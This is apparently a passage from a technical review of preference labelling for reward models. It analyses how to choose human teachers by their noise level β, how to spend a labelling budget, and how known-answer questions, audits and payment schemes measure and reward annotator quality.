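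Judgements about AI outputs vary with the rater's background. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower harm ratings, while people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings. Background and psychological traits together explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included interactions between traits. This would probably have a modest effect on most raters' agreement scores, but a fixed pass mark could still exclude many more people from one group than from another. Cultural differences also affect the people who decide what counts as an error. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

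Ghafouri and colleagues found that education, income, politics, race and sex explained almost none of the variation in their inconsistency ratio among 97 annotators. This is somewhat reassuring, but the ratio is based on how consistent each annotator's own answers are. The risk of mistaking a different preference for error is greatest for scores that compare annotators with each other. The analysis also did not cover seniority or culture.

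A developer can measure how often each group of teachers agrees with the majority and how often its members repeat their own answers. If one group agrees with the majority less than others do but is just as consistent, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The group may have different values or may have read the instructions differently, and asking a few members to explain their choices would help to show which.

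## Choosing which teacher to ask next

The methods so far deal with labels already collected. A developer who has estimated each teacher's β can also use the estimates to choose who judges the next pair. Daniels-Koch and Freedman's rule was to ask the teacher with the highest β. Barnett and colleagues proposed a rule that sometimes picks a teacher who makes more mistakes, and in their simulation it produced a more accurate estimate of the reward.

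### The value of one answer

Their system keeps a belief, which is a probability for each reward function that might be the true one. When a teacher answers, the system multiplies each probability by the chance that this teacher would have given this answer if that reward function were true, then rescales the results to add up to one. It can run this calculation for both possible answers before it asks anybody. For each teacher it computes

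expected error = P(answer A) × (error of the belief after A) + P(answer B) × (error of the belief after B)

and it asks the teacher with the lowest result. The value of information is the amount by which the expected error falls below the current error. Barnett and colleagues measure error in two ways, by the squared distance between the belief and the true reward and by how little probability the belief gives to the truth. They reject a measure from earlier work on choosing pairs, which counts how much of the belief an answer rules out. A higher β always scores better on that measure, even when the resulting belief is no more accurate.

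Suppose the system already ranks output A above output B with certainty, but assigns equal probability to a gap of 0.5 and a gap of 2. A near-perfect teacher picks A in both cases, so the answer adds no information about the gap. A teacher with β = 1 picks A 62% of the time if the gap is 0.5 and 88% of the time if it is 2. If this teacher picks B, the probability of the larger gap drops from 50% to 24%.

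The table gives the share of the squared error that one answer removes on average. The last column is for a different situation, in which the gap is known to be 1 but the better output is unknown.

| Teacher's β | Picks A if the gap is 0.5 | Picks A if the gap is 2 | Error removed, order known | Error removed, only order unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 73% | 3% | 6% |
| 1 | 62% | 88% | 9% | 21% |
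| 1.8 | 71% | 97% | 13% | 51% |
| 4 | 88% | 99.97% | 6% | 93% |
| 10 | 99.3% | almost 100% | 0.3% | almost 100% |

A careful teacher is best for finding the order, but measuring the gap works best with a moderately careless one. One answer from even the best teacher for measuring the gap removes only 13% of the error. Telling a gap of 0.5 from a gap of 2 takes about 27 answers from the teacher with β = 1, allowing a 5% chance of error either way.

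When the system already has a rough estimate of the gap between two outputs, the information one label adds about the gap's size is proportional to β²P(1 − P), where P is the chance that the teacher picks the better output. For a given gap Δ, this is largest when βΔ is about 2.4, which makes P about 92%. A noisier teacher is therefore more useful only on pairs that the careful teacher gets right more than about 92% of the time. Judging by how often they agreed, InstructGPT's teachers were right on perhaps 84% of pairs, so a more careful teacher would usually be better for both purposes on a typical pair of chat replies.

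*Human irrationality* reports a similar effect for demonstrations. When the system correctly modelled a person's irrationality, some kinds of irrational behaviour revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did. The paper proves that Boltzmann behaviour can be arbitrarily more informative than perfect rationality, because a perfectly rational person would sometimes do the same thing whatever the reward was.

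### The restaurant experiment

Barnett and colleagues tested their rule on restaurant recommendations. Each restaurant had a cleanliness score and a spiciness score from 1 to 10, and was either vegan-friendly or not. The reward was a weighted sum of these three features, with each weight between −10 and 10. The 21 simulated teachers all judged by the same weights, and their β values were evenly spaced from 0 to 4. In each run, the system asked about 100 random pairs of restaurants and chose a teacher for each pair. The researchers repeated this 100 times, with new weights each time.

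By both measures of error, the value-of-information rule produced more accurate beliefs than always asking the teacher with β = 4, always asking the one with β = 1, or asking a random teacher. The rule chose teachers with a high β at the start, when it was still unclear which restaurants were better, and moved towards a lower β as the order became clear.

The weights and features in this set-up favour noisy teachers. They make the typical gap between two restaurants about 30, and at that gap even a teacher with β = 0.2, the lowest value above zero, picks the better restaurant 99.8% of the time. The ideal β for measuring a gap of 30 would be 0.08, so nearly all the teachers are too reliable for their choices to reveal much about the size of the gap. If the teachers found the comparisons harder, the same rule would choose careful teachers more often.

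Some of the gain may also be irrelevant to recommending restaurants. Doubling all three weights doesn't change which restaurant is better, and a perfectly rational teacher would give the same answers either way. Barnett and colleagues therefore prove that the belief converges on the true weights only for teachers with a positive, finite β. Both of their error measures penalise a belief that gets the proportions between the weights right but their overall size wrong. They don't report how often each method would have recommended the wrong restaurant.

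### When only the order matters

A developer who uses the reward model to pick the best of several replies only needs to know how the replies rank, so the most careful teacher is the natural choice. Reinforcement learning also depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between the replies' rewards, but a careful teacher can still reveal these if the developer can choose which pairs of replies the teacher compares.

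Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of accuracy and tone. A perfectly rational teacher can say whether one extra point of accuracy is worth more than two extra points of tone. If it is, the next pair can set one point of accuracy against four points of tone. Once the answers bracket the exchange rate, each further question can halve the remaining range, so ten more questions narrow it to about a thousandth of its width. A noisy teacher with the ideal β would have to give about 230 answers to estimate a single gap in reward to within 10%. Barnett and colleagues drew their pairs at random, so they could not choose each question based on earlier answers. Developers can't precisely adjust the accuracy and tone of real chat replies, so they could only approximate this method.

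### What the rule needs to know about β

A teacher's labels determine only the product of β and the reward gap, so the system must already know that teacher's β to measure the gap from the teacher's mistakes. Without knowing β, it can still learn which option has the higher reward, as long as β is positive.

Barnett and colleagues assume that every teacher's β is known, which they name as a limitation. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) concludes that overestimating β is especially harmful. Suppose two outputs differ in reward by 1, the system gives each a 50% chance of being the better one, and the teacher's β is 1. The teacher picks the worse output 27% of the time. After such a mistake, the probability the system assigns to the true order falls to 27% if it uses the correct β, but to 0.7% if it uses a β of 5. A system that also chooses its teachers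 might then treat the order as settled and turn to noisier teachers to measure the reward gap, which would make the mistake slow to correct.

The same paper found that inferring β from a person's behaviour avoided this harm in simulations with known biases and in a study with real users. However, inferring β requires labels, and the experiment with 21 teachers doesn't account for them.

### The Hidden Utility Bandit

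Barnett and colleagues' rule looks only one question ahead, treats every teacher as equally expensive, and doesn't determine when to stop asking and act. Freedman and colleagues add these decisions in a model called the Hidden Utility Bandit. In a bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses among slot machines, called arms, whose payouts are unknown.

The model has items, arms and teachers. Each item has a hidden utility, and each arm produces items with fixed but unknown probabilities. Each teacher has a known β and a known price. At every step the system does one of two things:

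- It pulls an arm, sees which item comes out and receives the item's utility without seeing the amount.
- It asks a teacher, pays the price, and learns which of two randomly chosen items the teacher prefers.

The goal is to collect as much utility as possible, with later steps counting for less. All the teachers share one utility function and differ only in β and price.

In the paper's main example, the system recommends AI conferences to a PhD student. The items are three kinds of paper, the arms are three conferences with different mixtures of them, and the teachers are professors. Suppose an application paper is worth 8, a benchmark paper 5 and a theory paper 1. One conference offers 80% application papers and 20% theory, for an average of 6.6. A second offers 20% application papers and 80% benchmarks, for an average of 5.6. If an application paper were worth 6, the averages would be 5.0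 and 5.2, and the second conference would be better even though the three kinds of paper would still rank in the same order. The system therefore needs to know something about the sizes of the gaps between the papers' values.

### How Active Teacher Selection plans

Freedman and colleagues' solution, Active Teacher Selection (ATS), rewrites the model as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to describe problems in which a system must act without observing the full state. The hidden state is the items' utilities and the arms' probabilities, which never change. At each step, the system either pulls an arm or asks a teacher. The reward for pulling an arm is its average utility, and the reward for asking a teacher is minus the price. The system then receives an item from the arm or a preference from the teacher, and updates its belief about the hidden state.

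Finding an exact solution is usually infeasible, so ATS uses a planner called POMCPOW. The planner builds a search tree by drawing possible states from the current belief and simulating what would happen after different sequences of actions. At the end of each branch, it estimates the remaining reward with a quick simulation that follows a fixed rule. Freedman and colleagues tried three rules, and always pulling the arm that currently looks best worked better than choosing random arms or random actions. With enough simulations per step, the planner's choice converges on the best action given the belief, but the paper gives no guarantee for a limited number.

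Planning ahead lets ATS ask a teacher only when the answer could change its decision. If one conference is clearly best no matter how much an application paper is worth, ATS has no reason to spend a day asking about that value.

### The paper-recommendation results

The researchers ran each method 25 times on each of 20 versions of the conference problem, with 1,000 steps per run. They compared ATS with random behaviour and with a "naive" method that explores at random for 50, 100 or 200 steps, estimates the utilities once and then always picks the conference that looks best. ATS earned the most discounted reward and estimated the utilities most accurately. It found the best conference about as often as the naive methods that explored for 100 or 200 steps.

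The professors had β values of 0, 0.01 and 50, and asking one used up a day but carried no other penalty. The naive method is a weak baseline here because the researchers had it rely on the professor with β = 0.01, who does barely better than guessing. It estimates the gap between two items by dividing the log-odds of the answers by β, which here means multiplying by 100. After 200 steps it has about 11 of this professor's answers for each pair of items. If seven of the 11 favour one item, it estimates a gap of 56, while the real gaps in the example are at most 7.

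With these values of β, the noisy professor is very unlikely to be more informative than the careful one, although Freedman and colleagues suggest that this can sometimes happen in this problem. To tell whether an application paper beats a benchmark paper by 1 or by 3, the system would need about 108,000 answers from the professor with β = 0.01. The professor with β = 50 would pick the application paper every time in both cases, so those answers wouldn't separate the two. The system would need only about 24 answers from a professor with β = 1, whom the experiment didn't include. ATS probably estimated the utilities well by learning their order from the careful professor and combining it with the short list of values it considered possible.

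A separate comparison tested whether it helps to choose the teacher. One version of ATS picked a specific professor, while the other decided when to ask but got a random professor, as in ordinary RLHF. The version that picked its professor earned more throughout. The other pulled all the arms about equally often and typically failed to find the best one.

This is good evidence that a system should avoid people who guess, since two of the three professors are close to guessing. But the failure is surprisingly large, because a random professor from this group is right about two-thirds of the time, and the majority of 31 such answers would be right about 97% of the time. Part of the problem may therefore be how the planner represents the random professor. The experiment also didn't include a version that plans when to ask but always asks the professor with the highest β. With these three professors,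 that rule would probably have done as well as ATS.

In an appendix, Freedman and colleagues set the professors' prices at 1, 2 and 3 and multiplied them by different amounts. As the prices rose, ATS asked less often, as a planner should. It also took longer to find the best conference, and its total reward fell slightly.

### Medical tests as teachers

The model can describe any noisy source of comparisons. In a case study, Freedman and colleagues simulate a trial of COVID-19 vaccines with medical tests as the teachers. They estimate that a symptom survey costs $1.20, an antigen test $42 and a PCR test $62. The arms are Vaccine A, Vaccine B and no vaccine. The items are a patient's symptoms, with a utility of 8 for none, 3 for a cough and 0.5 for a fever.

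ATS found the best vaccine, Vaccine A, with few tests. A baseline that chose among the three arms at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more reward, but it never learned which vaccine was best. Vaccine A gives an average reward of 7.5 per step, and a random arm gives 6.1. Tests and early mistakes must therefore have reduced ATS's reward by at least 18% compared with using Vaccine A from the start.

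ATS is supposed to maximise reward, so this is a poor result. It could be bad luck, because a planner that does well on average can still lose on a particular problem, and the case study has only one. The problem also has five times as many possible states as the conference problem, so the planner may have needed more simulations. Freedman and colleagues defend ATS by giving the trial a second goal, to identify the best vaccine. That goal is reasonable for a real trial, since the result would guide later treatment, but the reward in the simulation doesn't include it.

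The prices of the tests hardly matter in this simulation. The paper says it multiplied them by 0.05, but the values in its table fit a factor of 0.005, which makes a PCR test cost 0.31 and a survey 0.006. Every test also uses up a step in which the system could have vaccinated somebody, and a vaccination is worth about 6, much more than the difference in price between any two tests.

The simulated tests also seem more accurate than real ones. Their β values are 0.36, 1.32 and 2.54, which correspond to accuracies of 59%, 79% and 93% if the gap between a healthy and an infected patient is 1. But the gap between no symptoms and a fever in the simulation is 7.5, and at that gap even the survey is right 94% of the time. The researchers apparently didn't divide by the gap when they converted the real accuracies into β. A cheap survey this accurate makes the simulated problem much easier than a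 real trial.

### Two faulty bounds on the number of questions

Freedman and colleagues also give formulas for the number of questions needed to learn the utilities. Let p be the accuracy of the worst teacher on the hardest pair, r the number of correct answers needed, and κ the required confidence. The printed upper bound is

t ≤ r(1 − p) / (pκ)

This falls as κ rises, so higher confidence would take fewer questions. With r = 10 and p = 0.75, it gives 6.7 questions for 50% confidence and 3.5 for 95%, both fewer than the ten correct answers required. The proof counts only the wrong answers. It also bounds the probability of needing exactly t questions, when it should bound the probability of needing more than t.

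The inequality used in the proof also gives a correct bound. The average number of wrong answers before the tenth correct one is r(1 − p)/p, or 3.3, so the chance of 67 or more wrong answers is at most 5%. With the ten correct answers, 77 questions are therefore enough for 95% confidence. The exact number is 17, so even the corrected bound is loose.

The lower bound is for getting a correct answer at least once on each of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs of items:

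t ≥ [log(κ/p) / log(1 − p)] × N(N − 1)/2

The proof divides by log(1 − p), which is negative, without reversing the inequality. For p = 0.75, κ = 0.95 and three items, the formula gives a minimum of −0.5 questions, which is meaningless. The developer would actually need three questions for each pair, or nine in total. Even then, the system couldn't identify which answers were correct.

The paper says the bounds are informative when at least one teacher has a positive β. But p is the accuracy of the worst teacher, so a single teacher who guesses, like one of the three professors, makes p 0.5. The experiments don't use the bounds, so this doesn't affect them.

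### Choosing teachers for larger reward models

The results from Barnett and colleagues and from Freedman and colleagues all come from simulated teachers and small reward functions, with a few features or items and a limited set of possible values. Freedman and colleagues chose this setup so that they could compute the belief exactly and see the effect of teacher choice more easily. A neural reward model has far too many parameters to store the belief as a table of probabilities.

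*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) comes closest to a realistic case. It keeps a language model fixed and learns only a final layer, which turns the model's 3,072 internal features into a score. The algorithm chooses the pair and the teacher together to reduce the uncertainty in all the layer's weights at once. For a given pair, it chooses the teacher with the highest β²P(1 − P), the quantity that peaks at 92% accuracy. A teacher's β can differ between topics.

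Liu, Shi and Sun use this formula to prove that the most rational teacher isn't always the most informative. They conclude that a developer with legal questions should include non-lawyers among the teachers. The theorem doesn't support that advice for difficult questions, because a layperson with a lower β is less informative than a lawyer who is right less than 92% of the time on a pair.

In a simulation with 20 teachers and 1,000 labels, the average error in the learned weights was 3.30 when the algorithm chose neither the teachers nor the pairs, 2.16 when it chose only the teachers, 1.48 when it chose only the pairs and 1.25 when it chose both. The ranking makes sense, but the errors are large. A learner that set every weight to zero would have an error of 1.12, or 1.25 if the figures are squared errors, as their label in the paper suggests.

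They also used PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings, with its participants sorted into 14 groups and its questions into 22 topics. Each group counted as one teacher. After estimating a β for every group and topic, the algorithm chose 5,000 labels in batches of 50 or 100. The table gives the reward model's average accuracy on nine parts of RewardBench and the average score, out of 100, that people gave the replies it picked from two to four candidates.

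| What the algorithm chose | RewardBench (50 / 100) | Score of picked replies (50 / 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs and teachers | 68.3 / 68.1 | 69.7 / 69.8 |
| Teachers only | 64.0 / 64.6 | 69.3 / 69.1 |
| Pairs only | 63.7 / 61.6 | 68.4 / 68.4 |
| Neither | 62.7 / 64.4 | 68.7 / 69.3 |

Choosing both teachers and pairs clearly helped on RewardBench. Choosing only teachers added 1.3 points with batches of 50 and 0.2 with batches of 100, and with the larger batches it slightly lowered the score of the picked replies. These results show little sign that choosing teachers helps much without also choosing pairs.

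The test of teacher choice is also indirect. Each comparison in PRISM was judged by one participant, so the data can't show how a different group would have answered. To fix the scale of β, the researchers assumed that all 14 groups were equally reliable on one of the topics. PRISM was designed to record how preferences vary between people and cultures, but this model can represent that variation only as a difference in β.

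Liu, Shi and Sun tested the effect of wrong β values by adding a random amount, up to 3, to true values between 0 and 2. The results remained stable, but the researchers describe using the wrong values only to choose pairs and teachers. The test therefore doesn't cover the more serious risk of using a wrong β to fit the reward, which would distort the gaps directly.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) gives a faster way to maintain a belief about which reward model is right when the model is a full neural network. The method lets the network's parameters vary only along a small number of directions and updates a normal distribution over these after each label. The system can then draw many plausible reward models and ask about the pair whose answer should reveal most about which of them is right. On simulated control tasks,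 this needed no more labels than four other methods and ran much faster. The method chooses only the pair, but its formula already contains a β, so a developer could repeat the calculation with each teacher's β and pick the best combination of pair and teacher. The paper doesn't test this.

Research on labelling in general treats choosing who labels an item as a separate step. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) argues that a system should decide whether to ask a human or a language model, and then which one. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) studies the choice between a cheap and an expensive rater when testing AI systems. It finds that choosing item by item is better than a random split in the right proportion only if the cheap rater's error varies between items. The same reasoning suggests that choosing a teacher for each comparison helps mainly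 when the teachers are good at different things.

Choosing teachers this way also makes it harder to check them afterwards, because a score based on agreement underrates the teachers who are given the difficult pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics of the field, describes estimating uncertainty reliably as a largely open problem when the system chooses comparisons as it goes and annotators differ.

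Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β may vary with seniority, education or culture, leading a system to ask some groups too rarely. This could do more lasting damage than down-weighting their labels after collection, because a developer can reverse a weight later but can't recover labels the system never requested. The researchers suggest limiting how unevenly a system distributes its questions. Sending every teacher a small random share of the pairs would also help, because developers could use the comparable labels to update each β and notice when a group's preferences differ.

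## Spending a fixed labelling budget

A developer with a fixed labelling budget can spend it on new pairs, more labels for the same pairs, better teachers, or tests of the current teachers. Comparing these options requires a common unit, the amount of evidence in one label.

### What a more reliable label is worth

Count a label as +1 for output i and −1 for output j, and let P be the chance that the teacher would choose i without flips. As shown earlier, flips shrink the average label from 2P − 1 to (1 − 2e)(2P − 1). On a close pair, the two answers are about equally common whatever the flip rate, so the average of n labels has a standard error of about 1/√n. The average divided by its standard error is then

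(1 − 2e)(2P − 1)√n

To keep this ratio constant as e rises, n has to grow in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)². The evidence in one label is therefore roughly proportional to (1 − 2e)².

| Accuracy on clear pairs (1 − e) | (1 − 2e)² | Worth in 70% labels |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 4 |
| 100% | 1 | 6.25 |

One label from a teacher who is right 90% of the time is worth about four from a teacher who is right 70% of the time, so the break-even price for a 90% label is about four times the price of a 70% label. If a 70% label costs $0.25, a 90% label is worth up to $1.00 and a perfect one up to $1.56. If the teacher believed to be 90% accurate is really right 85% of the time, each label is worth only about three times the 70% price. If each pair also costs $0.10 to prepare, the break-even price for a true 90% label rises to $1.30, because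 the better teacher needs fewer pairs.

Liu and colleagues estimated that each annotated pair in the Skywork-Reward-V2 project cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took ten seconds to five minutes. If a label that is correct 70% of the time costs $0.10, even a perfect label is not worth $0.70.

The factor of four applies when a reward model combines weak evidence from many close pairs. Settling the answer to a single pair takes more labels. If each label is 70% accurate, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%, and it takes nine to match one label that is 90% accurate. A developer who needs correct answers to individual pairs, such as for a test set, can therefore justify paying more for a good teacher than a developer who only needs training data.

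The rule covers only random errors, since more labels don't remove a bias that teachers share. It also assumes that each new pair gives the reward model new information. In one of the Skywork experiments, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial data brought almost no improvement, while adding curated pairs steadily improved the reward model.

### One label per pair or several

Suppose a developer can afford 12,000 labels. *Clean or Annotate*, a 2021 paper on annotation budgets, compares labelling 12,000 examples once with labelling 4,000 examples three times and taking the majority vote. If teachers are right 70% of the time, the rule gives the single labels 12,000 × 0.16 = 1,920 units of evidence, where one unit is a perfect label. The majority votes give 4,000 × 0.32, or about 1,290. Voting loses a third of the evidence because it treats a 2–1 vote like a 3–0 vote. Training on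 the individual labels avoids this loss, but the reward model is still trained on only a third as many different pairs.

When teachers are right 70% of the time, taking the majority of three labels per pair gives more evidence per dollar than single labels once preparing a pair costs about as much as a single label. A language model can write two replies very cheaply, so it is usually better to spend the budget on new pairs, unless specialists have to write the prompts.

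Earlier research on crowdsourcing found similar conditions. According to *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017), Sheng and colleagues (2008) showed that the value of repeated labels depends on the cost of an unlabelled example relative to a label. Ipeirotis and colleagues (2014) found that repetition helps only when worker quality is below a threshold. In work on budget-optimal task allocation, Karger, Oh and Shah (2014) proved that their method of combining answers beats majority voting once each item has more than a certain number of labels.

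None of these results uses a trained model to judge the workers. Khetan and colleagues show that adding one favours collecting a single label per example. Their algorithm alternates between training a classifier and using the classifier's predictions to estimate each worker's confusion matrix, like the loop described earlier for reward models. Two rounds were enough in their experiments.

For a fixed number of labels, they prove an upper bound on the classifier's excess error that is proportional to

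√r / (1 − 2u)

where r is the number of labels per example and u measures how much doubt about the true answer remains after r labels. More labels per example reduce u but also reduce the number of examples, which is why √r appears on top. When all workers are equally accurate, one label per example gives the lowest bound if they are right at least 82.5% of the time. For 70% workers, the bound is lowest at about seven labels.

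A developer whose teachers are right 70% of the time may not need seven labels per pair, because the formula gives an upper bound that can be far above the actual error. In experiments, Khetan and colleagues found that single labels were best at much lower accuracies than the formula suggests. The theorem also assumes plenty of data, two possible answers, a classifier that can learn the task well, and workers whose error rates don't depend on the example.

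In one experiment, 100 simulated workers labelled images from CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten categories. About a fifth of the workers were always right and the rest guessed. With the total number of labels fixed, the algorithm made the fewest errors when each image had one label. A version of Dawid and Skene's method, which doesn't use the classifier to judge workers, improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five. Single labels also worked best on ImageNet, a larger image collection, with 1.2 million simulated labels, and on MS-COCO, with 35,000 sets of annotations from real workers.

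These tests were easier than preference labelling in two ways. Each CIFAR-10 worker labelled about 500 images, whereas MultiPref's workers averaged about 180 labels. Images also have correct labels, so when a classifier's label differs from a worker's, the classifier's is probably right, whereas a reward model's prediction may differ from a teacher's choice because the teacher has different values.

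MultiPref would allow a direct test on preferences, because each pair has four labels. Researchers could train one reward model on a single label for every pair and another on all four labels for a quarter of the pairs. *ResponseRank* trains on one randomly chosen label per pair to imitate ordinary practice, but it doesn't make this comparison. When it uses only part of the dataset, it adds one annotator's comparisons at a time, because choosing comparisons at random could leave some annotators with only one. A developer who wants to estimate reliability has the same reason to collect many labels from each of a few teachers.

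A developer ranking a fixed list can't replace a difficult pair with a new one. For that case, Chen, Jiao and Lin (2016), in *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing*, recommend spending more on ambiguous pairs, but warn that uncontrolled repetition wastes money. There is less reason to keep collecting labels on such pairs when training a reward model, because misordering two nearly equal replies does little harm.

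Labelling each pair once covers more kinds of prompt and reply but makes the teachers' reliability harder to estimate. A reward model can help estimate it, with the risks described earlier. A practical compromise is to have every teacher label one small common set of pairs and collect single labels for the rest.

### A budget of $10,000

Suppose the developer has $10,000, labels cost $0.50 each and new pairs are free. Ten of the 20 teachers are right 90% of the time and the other ten 60%, but the developer doesn't know which are which. A label from a randomly chosen teacher is right 75% of the time, so it carries 0.25 units of evidence.

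The developer could test each teacher on 20 questions with known answers and keep those who get at least 16 right. About 96% of the good teachers and about 5% of the weak ones would pass. The teachers' answers would cost $200. If an expert charges $5 to prepare each question, the answer key would cost another $100.

| Use of the $10,000 | Evidence, in perfect labels |
|---|---|
| One label on each of 20,000 pairs | 5,000 |
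| Three labels and a majority vote on each of 6,667 pairs | 3,150 |
| New teachers who are right 90% of the time, at $1.00 a label | 6,400 |
| The same new teachers at $2.00 a label | 3,200 |
| Test, then keep everyone and weight labels by reliability | at most 6,600 |
| Test, then give all the work to those who pass | 11,500 |

Testing is so valuable here because half of the present teachers are already good and cost no more than the others. The developer gains most by moving work to them, though giving all of it to the ten good teachers would take twice as long unless they can work more hours. If the labels have already been collected, the developer can only weight them, and perfect knowledge of everyone's reliability then adds 36% to the evidence.

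The developer could save the $100 cost of the answer key by having all 20 teachers label the same 20 pairs, then comparing each teacher with the majority of the other 19. If errors are independent, that majority is right more than 99% of the time, but a mistake that most teachers share would count as correct. The 400 labels cost $200 and cover only 20 pairs.

Twenty pairs are enough to tell these two groups apart but not to measure anyone's accuracy well. The standard error is about seven percentage points for a teacher with 90% accuracy and 11 for one with 60%. To bring both below five points, each teacher would have to label about 100 common pairs, which would cost $1,000, or a tenth of the budget.

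With the same teachers, spending $300 on a test is worthwhile only if the total budget is above about $520.

Testing is also a poor use of the budget when the teachers are similar. Suppose half are right 78% of the time and the other half 72%. Telling them apart with a 5% chance of error either way would take about 560 questions per teacher. With the answer key, this would cost $8,400 and leave enough for only about 1,000 units of evidence, compared with 5,000 without testing. A shorter test of 50 questions would sort about 69% of the teachers correctly, and its benefit would barely cover its cost. Even free, perfect estimates of each teacher's reliability would add only 1.4% to the evidence if the developer used them just to weight the labels.

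### Known-answer questions

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), Liu, Cai and colleagues studied how to choose questions with known answers. They recommend questions whose answers are certain and which look like the rest of the work, so that teachers can't spot them and take more care over them. To find candidates cheaply, they use an existing reward model and pick the pairs on which its predictions are most confident. On most of the six preference datasets they tested, the model's predictions matched more than 90% of the labels among the most confident tenth of pairs. They suggest using between a few tens and a hundred such questions, because teachers may be able to cheat if there are too few.

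A reward model that favours long replies may be most confident about pairs where one reply is much longer. Teachers who share this bias would score higher on a test made of such pairs. The paper suggests having human experts check the selected questions, which should catch some of these cases but adds to the cost.

The researchers tried the method with 90 annotators on Prolific, a platform for recruiting study participants. Each annotator chose the safer reply in nine comparisons, two of which were test questions. Half of the annotators got ordinary-looking test questions that the reward model had selected. The other half got the same questions with a note telling them which reply to choose. Everyone could earn a bonus of half the base pay by answering both test questions correctly.

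| Type of test question | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The accuracy figures are for the seven other comparisons. Both types of question identified annotators who were more accurate, but the evidence that ordinary-looking questions work better is weak. With 45 people in each group and seven comparisons per person, the four-point difference between the two gaps is smaller than its standard error of at least five points.

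In one of the instructed questions, the note told annotators to choose a reply that explained how to hurt a former partner through social media posts. Someone who judged safety carefully but missed the note would fail the question, which could have reduced the gap for instructed questions.

Two questions are too few to judge an individual teacher. Someone who guesses has a 25% chance of passing both, and a teacher who is 90% accurate has a 19% chance of failing at least one. Questions whose answers are certain mainly detect carelessness and are a poor measure of skill on difficult pairs. A developer who needs expertise has to pay for questions that require it.

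### Expert audits and repeated questions

A developer can also have an expert relabel a random sample of a teacher's work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse the cost of this in *How Humans Help LLMs*. Like Cai and Li, they describe an annotator by attentiveness η, the probability that the annotator judges a pair rather than guessing. η equals 1 − 2e, so the evidence in a label is proportional to η². In their model, careful annotators can disagree because different people can prefer different replies.

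Random audits are inefficient because an expert may disagree with a perfectly careful annotator. Researchers calculated how many labels an ideal audit would need if the auditor knew what share of people prefer each reply. On three of four preference datasets, it took 100 to 500 labels per annotator to make the chance of misjudging someone reasonably low. They argue that a company able to pay for that much expert work might as well have the experts label the data.

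They propose showing each annotator some of their pairs again instead. If a careful annotator changes their answer with probability δ/2, the chance that two answers match is ½ + η(1 − δ)/2. This chance doesn't depend on the share of people who agree with the annotator. The table gives the number of checks needed to distinguish η = 1 from η = 0.8, with a 5% chance of error either way. The audit row assumes that 75% of people prefer the same reply on every pair and that the expert is no more predictable than anyone else.

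| Check | Match rate at η = 1 | Match rate at η = 0.8 | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert audit of random pairs | 62.5% | 60% | about 4,100 |
| Repeated pairs, δ = 0.02 | 99% | 89% | about 60 |
| Repeated pairs, δ = 0.64 | 68% | 64% | about 1,900 |
| Questions with certain answers | 100% | 90% | about 30 |

The case for repeated pairs depends on δ being small. Liu and colleagues used δ = 0.02 in their main calculation of what different payment schemes would achieve. But in the small repeat study in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same reply only 68% of the time. If they were fully careful, δ was 0.64, and repeated pairs would need about 30 times as many checks as with δ = 0.02. The true δ may have been lower, because some participants were probably careless. Even so, a developer should measure δ with people known to be careful before relying on repeated pairs.

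Known-answer questions do best in the table because their pairs are clear. An expert audit could get much of the same benefit by concentrating on clear pairs instead of drawing them at random. Repeats are most useful for matters of taste, where nobody can write an answer key.

### Paying for quality

The same paper models how a company could base an annotator's pay on checks. The company announces a payment scheme, and the annotator then chooses η, weighing the expected pay against the effort. The company can't see η, only the results of n checks. The benchmark is what the company could achieve if it could observe η directly.

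One scheme pays a fixed bonus to annotators who pass a required number of checks. The researchers prove that its shortfall from the benchmark shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the total number of checks. Another scheme pays in proportion to the share of checks passed, and its shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the fastest rate any scheme can achieve. Going from 25 to 100 checks would cut the shortfall to about 42% of its original size with the fixed bonus, and to 25% with proportional pay.

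The fixed bonus improves slowly because annotators adjust to it. With more checks, someone comfortably above the pass mark is almost sure to get the bonus, so they can save effort by moving closer to the mark, where luck still decides some bonuses. The model assumes annotators dislike risk, so the company has to pay them extra to accept a scheme in which luck matters. Proportional pay spreads the luck over many small amounts. If annotators didn't mind risk, proportional pay would match the benchmark with any number of checks.

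The results show how the shortfall changes as n grows, but not which scheme is better with 20 checks. The evidence comes from proofs and simulations with assumed costs of effort. The Prolific trial paid bonuses, but it offered everyone the same bonus, so it can't show whether bonuses made people more careful.

A more serious problem is that the annotator in the model can choose only how often to guess. A real annotator could earn full pay on repeated questions by always picking the longer reply. The developer can make this unprofitable by adding questions with known answers in which the longer reply is clearly worse.

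### Paying teachers for agreement

Peer prediction pays teachers according to how their answers compare with those of other teachers, so it needs no answer key. Liu and colleagues cite two papers on such payments, by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) and by Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013).

The simplest scheme pays two teachers whenever they choose the same reply from a pair. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 80%, they agree on 74% of pairs. But if both always choose the reply on the left, they agree every time and earn more for no work. A teacher who started to judge carefully would then match the other only half the time, so neither can gain by changing alone. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium because the labels contain no information.

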